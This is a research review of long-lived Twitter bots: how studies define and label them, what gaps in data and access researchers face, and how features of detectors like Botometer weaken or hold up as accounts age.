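The 82% figure shows that the long-lived accounts differed from legitimate ones early in their lives. It doesn't show that Twitter could easily have acted on the difference at the time. The classifier was trained on accounts that Twitter had already suspended, so its labels came from hindsight. An observer also can't identify the first tenth of an account's life until the account has ended.

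The test may also have been easier than a real search. Half of its accounts were long-lived suspended ones, compared with about one in 1,500 in the full data. At that rate, the classifier's precision would be much lower. The long-lived accounts also had to tweet in six months, while the legitimate ones did not, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish persistent users from casual ones. The results come from only one language and one year.

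The main gap is that Alfifi and Caverlee did not measure how well the same features separate short-lived accounts from legitimate ones, so the 85% accuracy for long-lived accounts has no benchmark. An accuracy of 95% for short-lived accounts would suggest that long-lived ones are harder to detect, while 80% would suggest that they are easier.

They also did not train a detector on short-lived accounts and test it on long-lived ones, but their results on repetition give some reason to expect that such a detector would struggle. Short-lived accounts stood out by repeating themselves, so a classifier trained on them might rely on repetition, which was a much weaker signal in the long-lived group. It might still do well if it relied on wording instead, because both suspended groups had low cross-entropy.

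### Promotional bots over twelve years

Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025), in *Bots Don’t Sit Still*, studied much older accounts. They took 2,615 promotional bots from ten collections that earlier researchers had labelled, and downloaded the bots' 2.8 million visible tweets. Their analysis covers 2009 to 2020. They call a bot short-lived if its tweets in the data span one to four years, mid-lived if five to eight, and long-lived if nine to twelve.

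Short-lived bots posted the most on average and repeated themselves the most. For some of them, more than 70% of tweets were near-copies of their earlier ones. Long-lived bots posted less, spread their posts more evenly over time and had a smaller, though still substantial, share of duplicates. About 60% of the tweets from both short-lived and long-lived bots contained a link, compared with over 79% for mid-lived bots.

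Tone hardly varied across the three groups, with roughly two-thirds of tweets neutral and 28% positive in each. Long-lived bots used the most languages, perhaps because operators aimed them at new markets. But an account that tweets for more years also has more chances to use another language.

Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that moderate behaviour may have helped the long-lived bots avoid detection. Their data support this only weakly, partly because the researchers could download only tweets that were still visible and so would have missed bots that Twitter had already suspended. The data therefore largely exclude accounts that Twitter removes within days, which are what most studies mean by "short-lived". A bot that ran for three years and then stopped counts as short-lived in their study, although it would have outlasted nearly all the accounts in the Arabic study.

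Lifespan is also related to when a bot started. The researchers sort the bots into three generations by the year of their first tweet in the data. Since the data end in 2020, bots in later generations cannot have reached the longer lifespans.

| First tweet in the data | Can last 1–4 years | Can last 5–8 years | Can last 9–12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2013–2016 | yes | yes | no |
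| 2017–2020 | yes | no | no |

Every long-lived bot in the study therefore belongs to the first generation, which posted the least per account. They may have posted less because they lasted, or because people built bots differently in 2010. Separating these explanations would require comparing first-generation bots with different lifespans.

The researchers say they collected at most the latest 3,200 tweets from each account, which causes a further problem. An account whose collected tweets span nine years (3,285 days) must have averaged about one tweet a day or less. A bot that posted ten times a day for ten years would be counted as short-lived, because its latest 3,200 tweets would cover only 320 days. The limit alone could therefore produce the finding that short-lived bots post often and long-lived ones do not.

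The limit does not seem to have applied to every account. One collection of 151 accounts supplied 1.08 million tweets, an average of about 7,200 each, which is more than twice the supposed maximum. These accounts make up 6% of the bots but 39% of the tweets, so any total in the study depends heavily on them.

The result on repetition is open to a similar objection. Alzahrani and colleagues count a tweet as a duplicate if it matches any other tweet from the same account. If two bots each choose at random from 1,000 stock messages, and the first has 100 tweets in the data while the second has 3,000, about 9% of the first bot's tweets will match another, compared with about 95% of the second's. The second bot appears far more repetitive even though both behave the same way. Self-similarity avoids this problem because it compares each tweet with only the ten before it.

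### Did the bots change over time?

Of the three generations of bots, the second posted the most, and 56.8% of its posts contained links. Replies were rare in the first generation and became common in the second. Each generation used more images than the last. In each generation, most posts contained duplicated text.

Alzahrani and colleagues also examined how 153 pairs of features correlate in each generation, for example whether posts with several hashtags tend to carry images. In the first generation, 45 pairs had a moderate correlation, positive or negative, and by the third, 113 did. They conclude that operators learned to combine features more deliberately. But the generations come from different collections, and Twitter changed over those years. Either could alter the correlations.

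To test for change over time, the researchers added up each of ten features, such as tweets with links, across all the bots in each year. They then used two standard tests to check whether each series was stationary, meaning that its average level and variability stay constant. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test starts from the assumption that a series is not stationary, which is rejected if the data provide enough evidence against it. The Kwiatkowski–Phillips–Schmidt–Shin (KPSS) test starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is stationary around either a fixed level or a steady trend.

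The ADF test found no significant evidence of stationarity in any of the ten series, which the researchers take to mean that all ten drifted. But the KPSS test, in its fixed-level version, found significant evidence of drift only in retweets and emojis. For the other eight series, neither test could reject its starting assumption. Both tests have little power with only 12 yearly values per series, so the results for those eight are inconclusive.

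Nine of the ten series slope upward. Tweets with links, for example, rose by about 22,400 a year. But these are totals for all the bots, so they rise whenever new bots join the data, even if no bot changes its behavior. The data also include only each account's latest tweets, a limit that removes more from the early years than from the late ones. The researchers suggest that this may have weakened the early trends, but it should make yearly totals slope upward more steeply.

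A companion paper, Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley's *Characterising Behavioural Families and Dynamics of Promotional Twitter Bots via Sequence-Based Modelling* (2025), comes closer to measuring change within accounts. The researchers sorted 388 of the bots into four families by the kinds of post they made, then divided each bot's tweets into a beginning, a middle and an end. One family of 101 bots mostly repeated messages with links, and did so more and more over time. Another family of 129 bots mostly wrote plain, unrepeated text, and its duplicates became rarer.

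This comparison follows the same accounts throughout, so differences between generations can't explain the changes. It doesn't support the idea that bots generally become less repetitive with age, since the two families moved in opposite directions. The "beginning" may be years into a busy bot's life because the older tweets are missing.

### A botnet that ran for 35 weeks

The Syrian case shows that a bot can post heavily and still last for months. Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016), in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, were collecting tweets about the civil war in 2012 when they noticed clusters of accounts that kept retweeting one another. Of 20 very busy accounts they examined, Twitter had suspended 17, all of which had stopped tweeting at the same moment on 20 November. They traced the retweets backwards and identified 130 accounts that had operated over 35 weeks. They think 15 of these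 may have belonged to real people who retweeted the bots without realising what they were.

The main bots typically posted more than 1,600 tweets a week, or one every six minutes around the clock. About half of their tweets were retweets, almost all from other bots in the network. One account did little except write new posts for the others to spread. The bots posted more often over time, reaching a peak median of 5,733 tweets a week in week 28. Twitter suspended the network about five weeks later.

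The researchers count 43 bots as short-lived because they disappeared within six weeks, typically after two, and 23 as long-lived because they lasted more than 25 weeks. The short-lived bots all date from the first 11 weeks, when the researchers think the operators were trying out prototypes. The long-lived bots must have started by about week 10 to fit into the 35-week period, so the two groups overlapped. Their different lifespans may therefore reflect which bots the operators chose to keep, as well as which ones Twitter caught.

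The team read and classified about 3,000 original tweets from the botnet and from ordinary users writing about Syria. The table shows the categories that differed most between the two groups.

| Type of tweet | Botnet | Other Arabic tweets | English tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 52.6% | 35.0% | 37.6% |
| Opinion | 12.4% | 45.3% | 25.8% |
| Unrelated to the war | 31.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Personal testimony | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
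| Spam or phishing | 1.3% | 1.0% | 24.9% |

The botnet posted hardly any commercial spam, so a filter for advertising or phishing would have found little. Many of its news posts linked to one of three websites connected to the Syrian state news agency. Other posts covered unrelated subjects, such as a hurricane in New York or a government jobs scheme, but carried the #Syria hashtag. The researchers believe the aim was to bury or distract from news of the war.

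The bots were conspicuous in other respects. Abokhodair and colleagues conclude that the network was not meant to imitate people in what it posted or how often. In one week, its accounts retweeted a single post 1,041 times. Spread over 130 accounts, that is about eight retweets each, so a simple count of repeated posts should have exposed many of them.

The researchers suggest that the botnet may have survived because it tweeted in Arabic. If Twitter policed Arabic less closely, the bots' long life is weak evidence that they were hard to detect. The botnet also casts doubt on the idea that long-lived bots survive by being moderate, since a bot can post hundreds of times a day for half a year if nobody acts against it.

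### Where the studies agree and conflict

These studies, too, draw the line between short and long lives in different places.

| Study | Short-lived | Long-lived | Posts per day by long-lived accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfifi and Caverlee | suspended within 30 days | tweeted in six or more months of 2015 | between 6.5 and 20 on average |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 1–4 years | 9–12 years | about one or fewer, where the download limit applied |
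| Abokhodair and colleagues | under 6 weeks | over 25 weeks | typically over 200 |

Studies conflict on whether long-lived bots post more than short-lived ones, partly because they count posts differently. The Arabic study found that long-lived accounts posted more in total, but its daily averages agree with the finding that short-lived bots post more per day. The Syrian bots are an exception by either measure. Long-lived bots posted anywhere from less than once to hundreds of times a day, so a detector can't treat either a low or a high posting rate as typical of them. The 2010 decoy study, in which slower bots lasted longer, may have described only one of several kinds of long-lived bot.

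The studies agree more on repetition. Long-lived accounts repeated themselves less than short-lived ones on Arabic Twitter and among the promotional bots, though the result for promotional bots may come partly from how the researchers counted duplicates. The Syrian study did not compare its two groups on repetition, but its bots survived despite repeating themselves heavily.

The Arabic and Syrian accounts also became more conspicuous shortly before Twitter suspended them. The Arabic accounts repeated themselves more, and the Syrian accounts posted faster. The Syrian network was already posting at rates no person could match, and the increase occurred across the network, so it was not caused by dormant accounts becoming active. In both studies, the accounts had shown signs of being bots for months before the change.

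## Collecting and labelling long-lived accounts

Researchers need known examples of long-lived bots to study them or train a classifier to detect them. To find these examples, they have relied on platform suspensions, decoy accounts, blacklists of malicious links, purchases from sellers of fake engagement, human annotators, and platforms' disclosures of state operations. Each method misses some long-lived bots, which often end up labelled as human in the data.

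### How an undetected bot gets a human label

In many datasets, an account counts as human by default. Alfifi and Caverlee's legitimate accounts, for example, were those that Twitter had not suspended, so they may include bots that Twitter missed.

Suppose 300 bots and 100 people share a habit, such as posting at the same hour every day, but the platform has suspended only 30 of the bots. A classifier trained on correct labels would estimate that 75% of accounts with this habit are bots, and would flag them. If the researchers label only suspended accounts as bots, the estimate falls to 7.5% and the classifier would not flag them.

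Testing won't reveal the mistake if the test labels come from the same source. The classifier will be scored as correct for not flagging the 270 bots that the platform missed. A better detector that flagged all 400 accounts would appear to produce 370 false positives, when only 100 were wrong.

Datasets that label accounts as bots based on suspensions are especially likely to mislabel long-lived bots, because a bot that is still running has not been suspended. Waiting longer before labelling corrects some of these errors, but many would remain. Of the Turkish trend bots that Elmas checked in 2023, 59% were still on Twitter, and such a dataset would have labelled that 59% as human.

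### What each method finds and misses

Suspensions supply the most labels, but they include long-lived bots only if the platform eventually caught them. They also include human accounts, since platforms suspend users for abuse as well as automation.

Decoys can catch bots that the platform has overlooked, but most of the bots they catch are young. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined 22,223 bots caught by decoys on Twitter over about eight months from December 2009. Very few of these bots had registered more than a month before the collection began, perhaps because Twitter and its users got rid of spam accounts quickly. Some may have survived for years. Alzahrani and colleagues used 205 accounts from this set, whose tweets run as late as 2021. But the decoy data cover only the start of their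 lives, and decoys miss bots that mostly interact with each other, as the Syrian bots did.

A classifier can also learn misleading patterns from such data. Hays and colleagues classified accounts in the decoy dataset with 91% accuracy using at most two yes-or-no questions per account, and the creation date was an important clue. A detector that relies on this clue would treat a bot's old age as evidence that it is human.

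Blacklists of malicious links can be used to label accounts of any age, and an older account has posted more links that might match. In a 2013 dataset that Hays and colleagues describe, researchers crawled Twitter and labelled accounts as spammers if they had posted a blacklisted link. They treated the rest of the crawled accounts as "genuine". A political bot that links only to news sites would therefore count as genuine, while a person who shared one malicious link by accident could count as a spammer.

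Human annotators can label any account they can see, including one that has run quietly for ten years. But they are likely to miss well-disguised bots, as users did in Cresci's comparison. Annotators often agree with one another, but they may share a mistaken idea of what a bot looks like. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more inclined to suspect accounts of being bots when they oppose the accounts' opinions.

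Annotation rules can also introduce errors. For TwiBot-20, a widely used dataset from 2020, the researchers discarded accounts on which their paid annotators disagreed too much, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The researchers also automatically labelled accounts with Twitter's verification badge as human. Hays and colleagues found that checking only for the badge gave the right label 82% of the time.

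Platforms have also disclosed accounts they attribute to governments. From 2018, Twitter published the posts of many such accounts after removing them, and these releases are useful for studying long-lived accounts. But the releases include only operations Twitter found and chose to disclose, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them. People ran many of the accounts, so a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise propaganda rather than automation.

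Buying activity from accounts gives stronger evidence for labelling them as bots, because the accounts did what the researcher paid for. Researchers cannot use this method to find bots that an operator keeps only for its own campaigns.

These differences in collection affect how well detectors work on other datasets. Hays and colleagues compared 11 public datasets using balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of genuine accounts that a classifier labels correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows four of the datasets. The middle column gives results for simple rules trained and tested on the same dataset, and the last column gives results for random forests trained only on the other datasets.

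| How researchers found the bots | Simple rules, same dataset | Trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys (2011) | 90% | 57% |
| Malicious links (2013) | 79% | 62% |
| Paid annotators (2020) | 80% | 55% |
| Several spam campaigns and purchased followers (2017) | 97% | 84% |

The random forests scored between 71% and 83% on accounts from the datasets they had trained on, but most did much worse on an unfamiliar dataset. The 2017 dataset is an exception, probably because it shares accounts and collection methods with some of the others. Its human accounts came from earlier research on natural disasters and had all tweeted the word "earthquake", so a classifier could separate them from the bots almost perfectly by looking for that word.

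A detector can therefore score well on a dataset by learning patterns that result from how the dataset's creators collected the accounts. A high score on weeks-old bots caught by decoys is poor evidence that the detector would find bots that have run for years.

### Retweet bots bought from vendors

Golbeck (2019) set up a Twitter account with no followers, posted tweets too dull to attract real interest, and paid vendors for 100 retweets of each. About three and a half years later, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2022), in *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, studied the accounts that had retweeted 18 of these tweets. They found 862 that Twitter had not suspended and downloaded up to 3,200 of each account's latest posts.

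Elmas and colleagues also used a larger group of accounts that Golbeck had found by looking up what else the bots retweeted. Golbeck assumed that whoever wrote those posts had paid for retweets too, and recorded the other accounts that retweeted them. This produced 6,112 more accounts, and Twitter had since suspended 5,332 of them. Elmas and colleagues kept only the suspended accounts, because some of the other 780 might be genuine.

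That was a sensible precaution, but it means most of the sample again depends on suspension. If some of the 780 were bots, the study left out bots that Twitter had failed to catch.

The two groups turned out to be very different:

| | 862 live accounts | 5,332 suspended accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | mostly 2009–2013 | 70% within four days in October 2013 |
| Retweeted heavily | March to August 2017 | April 2015 to September 2017 |
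| Probable origin | real people's accounts, hacked | fake accounts created in bulk |
| Had more followers than accounts they followed | about a quarter | more than half |

Most of the suspended accounts became active about 18 months after they were created, and most of the live ones were at least three years old when they began retweeting heavily. The bots then stayed active for roughly six months to two and a half years. Their age would not have triggered a detector that flags new accounts.

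Owners of 33 live accounts posted that somebody had hacked them, and some complained about retweets they had not made. The evidence that the other accounts were hacked is indirect. The live accounts showed no sign of bulk registration, and 322 of them had original tweets from before March 2017. Elmas and colleagues concluded that the live accounts were more likely hacked than fake.

Only 16% of the live bots had ever posted 50 or more times in one day, compared with 42% of the researchers' comparison group of human accounts. The bots typically waited about an hour between retweets. But 91% of their posts were retweets, against 34% for the human accounts. Bots hired to promote the same post retweeted it an average of 3.4 seconds apart. For posts that human users had retweeted about as often, the average gap was 1,469 seconds, or over 24 minutes.

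The purchase also exposed labelling errors in an earlier dataset of accounts that discussed stocks. The dataset included 797 of the 862 live bots, and the classifier used to label it had marked 133 of them, or about 17%, as human. Training a new classifier on that dataset would have taught it to label those bots as human.

Elmas and colleagues removed the 133 accounts from their human comparison group, but other bots may remain in it. 43% of the "human" accounts that mostly retweeted came from the same stock dataset. Some people use Twitter mainly to retweet, so this does not prove that those labels are wrong.

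A purchase shows only that an account acted as a bot at the time. The number of live accounts active each day fell from 379 on 25 August 2017 to 17 the next day, and never exceeded 40 again. If researchers label a hacked account as a bot for its whole history, a classifier will learn from years of a real person's posts and then years of silence. Elmas and colleagues therefore recommend that datasets state which period the annotators examined.

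Their results are also based on bots from a few vendors, who may have run them in similar ways. Other vendors' bots could behave differently.

### What disappears when researchers collect a dataset again

Twitter's terms did not let researchers publish large collections of tweets in full, so they shared lists of tweet IDs that other researchers could use to download the tweets again. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, measured how much data is lost this way. In May 2016, Zubiaga re-downloaded 30 datasets of tweets about events since 2012, such as elections and disasters. Of the 147 million original tweets, 81.4% were still available, as were 80.0% of their authors. For some of the older datasets, the figures were below 70%.

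The wording and hashtags of the remaining tweets did not differ significantly from those of the full datasets, but their authors, follower counts and most other account statistics did. For tweets from 2012, over 99% of the authors' follower counts had changed, rising by about 8,000 on average. A researcher who downloads an old bot dataset again may therefore pair a label from one year with features from another.

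Zubiaga studied tweets about events and did not test how well complete account histories survive. Losses are probably worse for bots, because a suspension removes everything an account has posted. Anyone who downloaded the retweet bots in October 2020 would have got only the live accounts, which were mostly active as bots for about six months, and missed the suspended ones, many of which had worked for over two years. Elmas and colleagues recovered part of the suspended accounts' history from a public archive of 1% of all tweets, but this gave them only about 62 posts per account, compared with about 1,550 for each live one.

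Deleted posts are harder to notice because the account is still there. According to Alzahrani and colleagues, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2013) showed that deletions are linked to particular kinds of content and behaviour. Some operators also delete posts strategically. Among the live retweet bots, 48 had fewer than 100 retweets left, probably because somebody had deleted the rest. Alzahrani and colleagues warn that data collected years later may contain too many cautious bots.

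### What outside researchers can obtain now

Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023. The following year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Botometer is still available in a reduced form called Botometer X. According to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, it provides archived scores and can calculate new ones from data that users supply. An archived score cannot show how a bot has behaved since Botometer calculated the score.

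In its developer terms of April 2026, X replaced flat rates of $200 and $5,000 with charges for each item, as Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. In July 2026, X listed prices of half a cent per post and one cent per user profile. At that rate, 3,200 posts from one account cost $16, and the 42.6 million tweets from Alfifi and Caverlee's long-lived accounts would cost $213,000. Downloading those tweets would take more than 14 months, because X caps pay-per-use customers at three million posts a month. Customers who need more must buy an enterprise plan.

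Researchers can also request data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU and research on "systemic risks" there, such as illegal content or harm to elections. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, which handles most of the large platforms, explains the two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to a platform for public data. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator vets them and then asks the platform for specific unpublished data.

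X has been slow to provide public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, of which €40 million was for restricting researchers' access. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X agreed in July to give eligible researchers free access, process their applications faster, and drop the contract terms that forbid them to scrape public posts. X has until January 2027 to make these changes. The board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it.

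Free access may still leave out the accounts that bot researchers most need. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of the research tools that TikTok and Meta already provide. They recorded posts that test accounts saw during two election campaigns, then searched for the same posts through the tools. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. On Instagram, a minimum follower count excluded 49% of the posts, and it would exclude any bot with few followers.

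Access to a platform's internal records could help vetted researchers study long-lived bots. The records may show when the platform first flagged an account, why it suspended the account, and what the account had posted before. Researchers could then separate bots that the platform failed to notice from ones that it noticed but left alone.

So far this route has produced little. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), which reports on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team's request for TikTok data, submitted the day the application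 portal opened in October 2025. About 80 working days later, the team learned that it had failed five of the seven conditions, including proof of independence from commercial interests.

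## Which classifier features weaken as an account ages

Features that average over an account's whole life tend to weaken as the account ages, because years of old activity outweigh a recent change in behavior. Features computed from the latest posts mostly avoid this problem. Botometer uses both kinds.

### Botometer's six classes of features

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, describe a version of Botometer with 1,150 features in six classes.

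| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Profile | the account's age in days; the number of digits in its username; whether it still has the default picture |
| Friends | the ages of the accounts it interacts with; the share of them that kept the default profile and picture |
| Network | density, the share of possible links that exist among users who retweet or mention one another; strength, how often those links occur |
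| Timing | the time between consecutive posts; the time between consecutive retweets |
| Content | the number of words in a post; the proportion of adjectives |
| Sentiment | how happy the words in a post are, according to a scored word list; the share of posts with emoticons |

"Friends" here means the accounts that a user retweets or mentions, and those that retweet or mention the user.

The total is so large because many features summarize the same list of values. For the gaps between posts, Botometer computes the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, two measures of the distribution's shape, and entropy. Entropy measures how varied the values are, and is zero if every gap is the same.

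Later descriptions of Botometer give similar totals for its features. In *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) count over 1,000 and note that it also reports a separate score for each class of features. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) gives about 1,200 features, and *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) gives more than 1,200 for version 4.

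Varol and colleagues downloaded at most the latest 200 posts from each account and the latest 100 posts that mentioned it. Botometer version 4 still used the latest 200 posts, according to *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*, a review by Botometer's developers. Most of Botometer's features therefore describe recent behaviour, however old the account is. The main exceptions are profile features, such as the account's age and total number of posts.

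When Varol and colleagues trained a classifier on one class of features at a time, profile features performed best. Profile and content features each gave an AUC above 90%, and each of the other classes gave an AUC above 80%.

The most informative features also depend on the type of bot. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020), which introduced version 4 of Botometer, trains a separate classifier for each type and combines their scores. For traditional spam bots, the most informative feature was how much the frequency of adjectives varied between posts. For fake followers, it was the highest ratio of accounts followed to followers. Ageing could therefore weaken the main signal for one type of bot without making another type harder to detect.

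### How old posts dilute new ones

An account that posts once a day for 1,000 days, then 100 times a day for 10 days, has made 2,000 posts in 1,010 days, or about two a day. A new account that posts 100 times a day for 10 days averages 100 a day. The table compares the two, assuming that every post in the busy period has a link and none of the earlier posts did.

| Feature | Old account | New account |
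|---|---|---|
| Posts per day since registration | 2 | 100 |
| Share of all posts with a link | 50% | 100% |
| Posts per day over the latest 200 posts | 100 | 100 |
| Share of the latest 200 posts with a link | 100% | 100% |

The old account's history lowers its lifetime posting rate by a factor of 50 because it includes so many quiet days. It only halves the share of posts that contain links, because the account posted little on those days. The account would have to keep posting 100 times a day for 980 days before its lifetime average reached 50 posts a day.

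The latest 200 posts avoid the dilution because they cover only the last two days. But for an account that posts once a day, they cover 200 days. The slowest campaign mentioned earlier from the 2010 decoy study sent 0.08 messages per bot per day, so a bot would take nearly seven years to send 200.

A window of recent posts also loses old evidence. If the account in the example goes back to posting once a day, then after 200 days its latest 200 posts will include none from the busy period, although its lifetime total will still count them.

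### What a long history does to each class

Among profile features, totals grow as an account ages, while lifetime rates fall if the account was quiet for most of its life. Other profile features, such as the number of digits in the username, stay the same unless the owner changes them.

Friends and network features come from recent interactions, so old activity does not dilute them much. They are less useful for an account that nobody interacts with. About 60% of the long-lived Arabic accounts that Alfifi and Caverlee studied never received a mention, so features based on incoming mentions have no data for those accounts.

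Timing features become more reliable with more posts, but a long silence can distort them. A bot might post every hour, fall silent for 300 days, and then resume. If its latest 200 posts include the silence, 198 of the 199 gaps between them last one hour and the other lasts 7,200 hours. The mean gap is about 37 hours, which hides the hourly schedule, but the median is still one hour. Botometer computes both, so a classifier could still detect the schedule.

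Content features weaken only when the posts a detector analyzes come from both before and after a change. Some may become stronger with age. Among the promotional bots that Alzahrani and colleagues studied, the long-lived ones used the most languages. Varol and colleagues found that their classifier tended to give high bot scores to people who posted in several languages, so a bot that adds languages over the years might become easier to flag. To reduce false positives among multilingual people, Varol and colleagues added a version of the classifier that ignores language.

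There is less reason to expect sentiment features to change, because the tone of the promotional bots hardly varied with lifespan.

### Detecting the change itself

A detector can compare an account's recent rate with its lifetime rate. In the example above, the old account's ratio is 100 to 2, or 50. The new account's ratio is only 1, so the detector must also use the recent rate to catch it. A person who returns after a long break or posts constantly during a football tournament can also have a high ratio.

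The ratio requires someone to decide in advance what counts as recent. A change-point test tries every date as a boundary and checks whether two averages, one before the date and one after, fit the posts much better than a single average. In the example, the best boundary is day 1,000. At the account's lifetime average, the last 10 days would contain about 20 posts, but they contain 1,000.

Smaller changes are much harder to distinguish from chance. An account that posts at random, once a day on average, has about a 0.3% chance of making 20 or more posts in a given 10-day period. But 1,000 days contain 100 separate 10-day periods, so the chance that at least one has 20 or more posts is about 29%. A test that searches a longer history must therefore require stronger evidence. People also tend to post in bursts, which makes false alarms more likely.

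Researchers have applied the same idea to other kinds of behaviour. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, a method that searches an account's timeline for sudden shifts in writing style, which may mean that someone has sold or automated the account. Ariyarathne and colleagues trained detectors on the distribution of an account's changes in behaviour, so a few large changes could affect the classification even if the average change was small.

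These methods need data from before and after the change. In the example, the latest 200 posts all come after day 1,000, so they show the high posting rate but not that the account used to be quiet.

### BotometerLite's lifetime averages

*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) presents a faster classifier that uses only an account's profile data and was later released as BotometerLite. With one access key, a researcher could look up 8.6 million profiles a day, compared with 43,200 accounts for the full Botometer.

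Five of its 20 features divide a total by the account's age in hours:

- posts made
- followers
- accounts followed
- posts liked
- public lists that include the account

BotometerLite also uses the five totals themselves and the ratio of followers to accounts followed. Eleven of its 20 features therefore depend on numbers that can build up over an account's life. The other nine include the length of the username and whether Twitter has verified the account.

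Account age dilutes growth rates just as it dilutes posting rates. A new account that follows 1,000 others in its first 10 days averages 100 a day. If an account had followed nobody for 1,000 days and then did the same, its average would be about one a day. Yang and colleagues found that a high rate of following others pushed the score towards "bot", so the older account would lose most of that signal.

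But a high total of accounts followed also pushed the score towards "bot", and both accounts have the same total. Other totals can help an older bot look human, because large numbers of followers and likes pushed the score towards "human" and a long-lived account has more time to build them up.

Yang and colleagues left account age out of the model. They considered it a product of when researchers had collected the data, and found in tests that including it made the classifier less accurate. A classifier could still learn some patterns related to age from the remaining features, because dividing an account's total posts by its posts per hour gives its age in hours.

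The paper does not report how accuracy varied with account age, so the effect of dilution on real accounts is unknown. On four datasets not used for training, the best model's AUC ranged from 60% to 99%. The lowest result was for Italian accounts that annotators had labelled by hand after collecting retweets. The full Botometer scored 71% on those accounts. Its extra information about recent posts may have helped, but the two classifiers were also trained on different data.

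Archived profiles can avoid the dilution. Each tweet that researchers collected through Twitter's interface came with a copy of the author's profile at that moment. Two copies of the old account's profile from days 1,000 and 1,010 would show its total rising from 1,000 posts to 2,000, or 100 a day. BotometerLite does not make this comparison, because it scores each copy separately.

In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (2022), researchers ran BotometerLite on the archived profile attached to each of an account's tweets and averaged the scores. This avoids judging an account by what it did years later, but each score still depends partly on lifetime averages, which dilute recent behavior.

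### Account age as a sign of trustworthiness

Botometer's full version includes account age among its profile features, according to Ferrara. Its first three versions were trained partly on bots caught with decoys in 2009 and 2010. Nearly all of those bots were new accounts, so these versions may have scored older accounts as more likely to be human. The developers dropped that dataset from the training data for version 4 and BotometerLite.

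Elmas found that the accounts people looked up on Botometer had a median age of 1,418 days, compared with 728 days for active accounts in general. Of the accounts they checked, 4.4% were 30 days old or younger, compared with 9.2% of active accounts. This doesn't show that older accounts are more likely to be bots, because the accounts people checked also had more followers and posted more, which gave people more chances to notice them.

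Unlike BotometerLite's developers, Yang, Harkreader and Gu, in *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* (2013), treat account age as one of the most dependable features, because nobody can change an account's registration date.

### Which features are hardest to evade?

Yang, Harkreader and Gu collected 485,721 Twitter accounts and the latest 40 tweets from each. They looked for links on Google's blacklist and links that tampered with a test computer when its browser opened them. They kept the accounts with such links in more than 10% of their tweets and checked those accounts by hand, which left 2,060 spammers.

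They then rebuilt four earlier detectors, designed by Lee and colleagues, Stringhini and colleagues, Wang, and Benevenuto and colleagues. They tested each detector with four learning algorithms on the spammers and on 20,000 accounts that had posted no malicious links in the data. Recall across the combinations of detector and algorithm ranged from 61%, for one using Wang's features, to 78%, for one using those of Benevenuto and colleagues.

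Yang, Harkreader and Gu added ten new features to eight existing ones. With a random forest, this raised recall from 73.7% to 84.8% and cut the false positive rate from 1.3% to 0.4%.

In a second test, the detector using the new features flagged 70 of 3,500 unlabelled accounts. Of these, 37 posted spam and 25 were suspicious advertisers. The researchers generously counted all 62 as correct, for a precision of 89%. Counting only the 37 spam accounts gives a precision of 53%.

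The spammers that earlier detectors missed had more followers and posts than spammers in general. Yang, Harkreader and Gu interpret this as deliberate evasion. But accounts also gain followers and posts as they age, so the same pattern could appear if detectors tended to miss older spammers. The researchers recorded each account's age but did not report whether the missed spammers were older than the rest, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

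To compare features, they proposed a formula for robustness:

R(F) = C(F) − P(F)

A feature's robustness is C(F), the cost to a spammer of evading feature F, minus P(F), the profit from the spam. If evasion costs 5 units and the spam earns 50, the robustness is −45 and evasion is profitable. Raising the cost of evasion to 200 makes the robustness 150 and evasion unprofitable. The researchers collected some prices, such as about half a cent to five cents per purchased follower, but had no figures for spammers' profits or most other costs, so they used the formula to argue for a rating of low, medium or high.

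| Rating | Features |
|---|---|
| High | account age; clustering coefficient; betweenness centrality; number of accounts followed divided by those accounts' median number of followers |
| Medium | ratio of accounts followed to followers; Wang's reputation score; share of followed accounts that follow back; three features of posts sent by unregistered software |
| Low | 15 features, including the number of posts, the share with links, repetition, posting rate and following rate |

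An account's clustering coefficient is the share of possible links among its neighbours that actually exist. Its betweenness centrality measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two other accounts. Ordinary users tend to follow people who know each other, while a spammer who follows strangers usually connects people who are not otherwise linked. This gives the spammer a low clustering coefficient and a high betweenness centrality.

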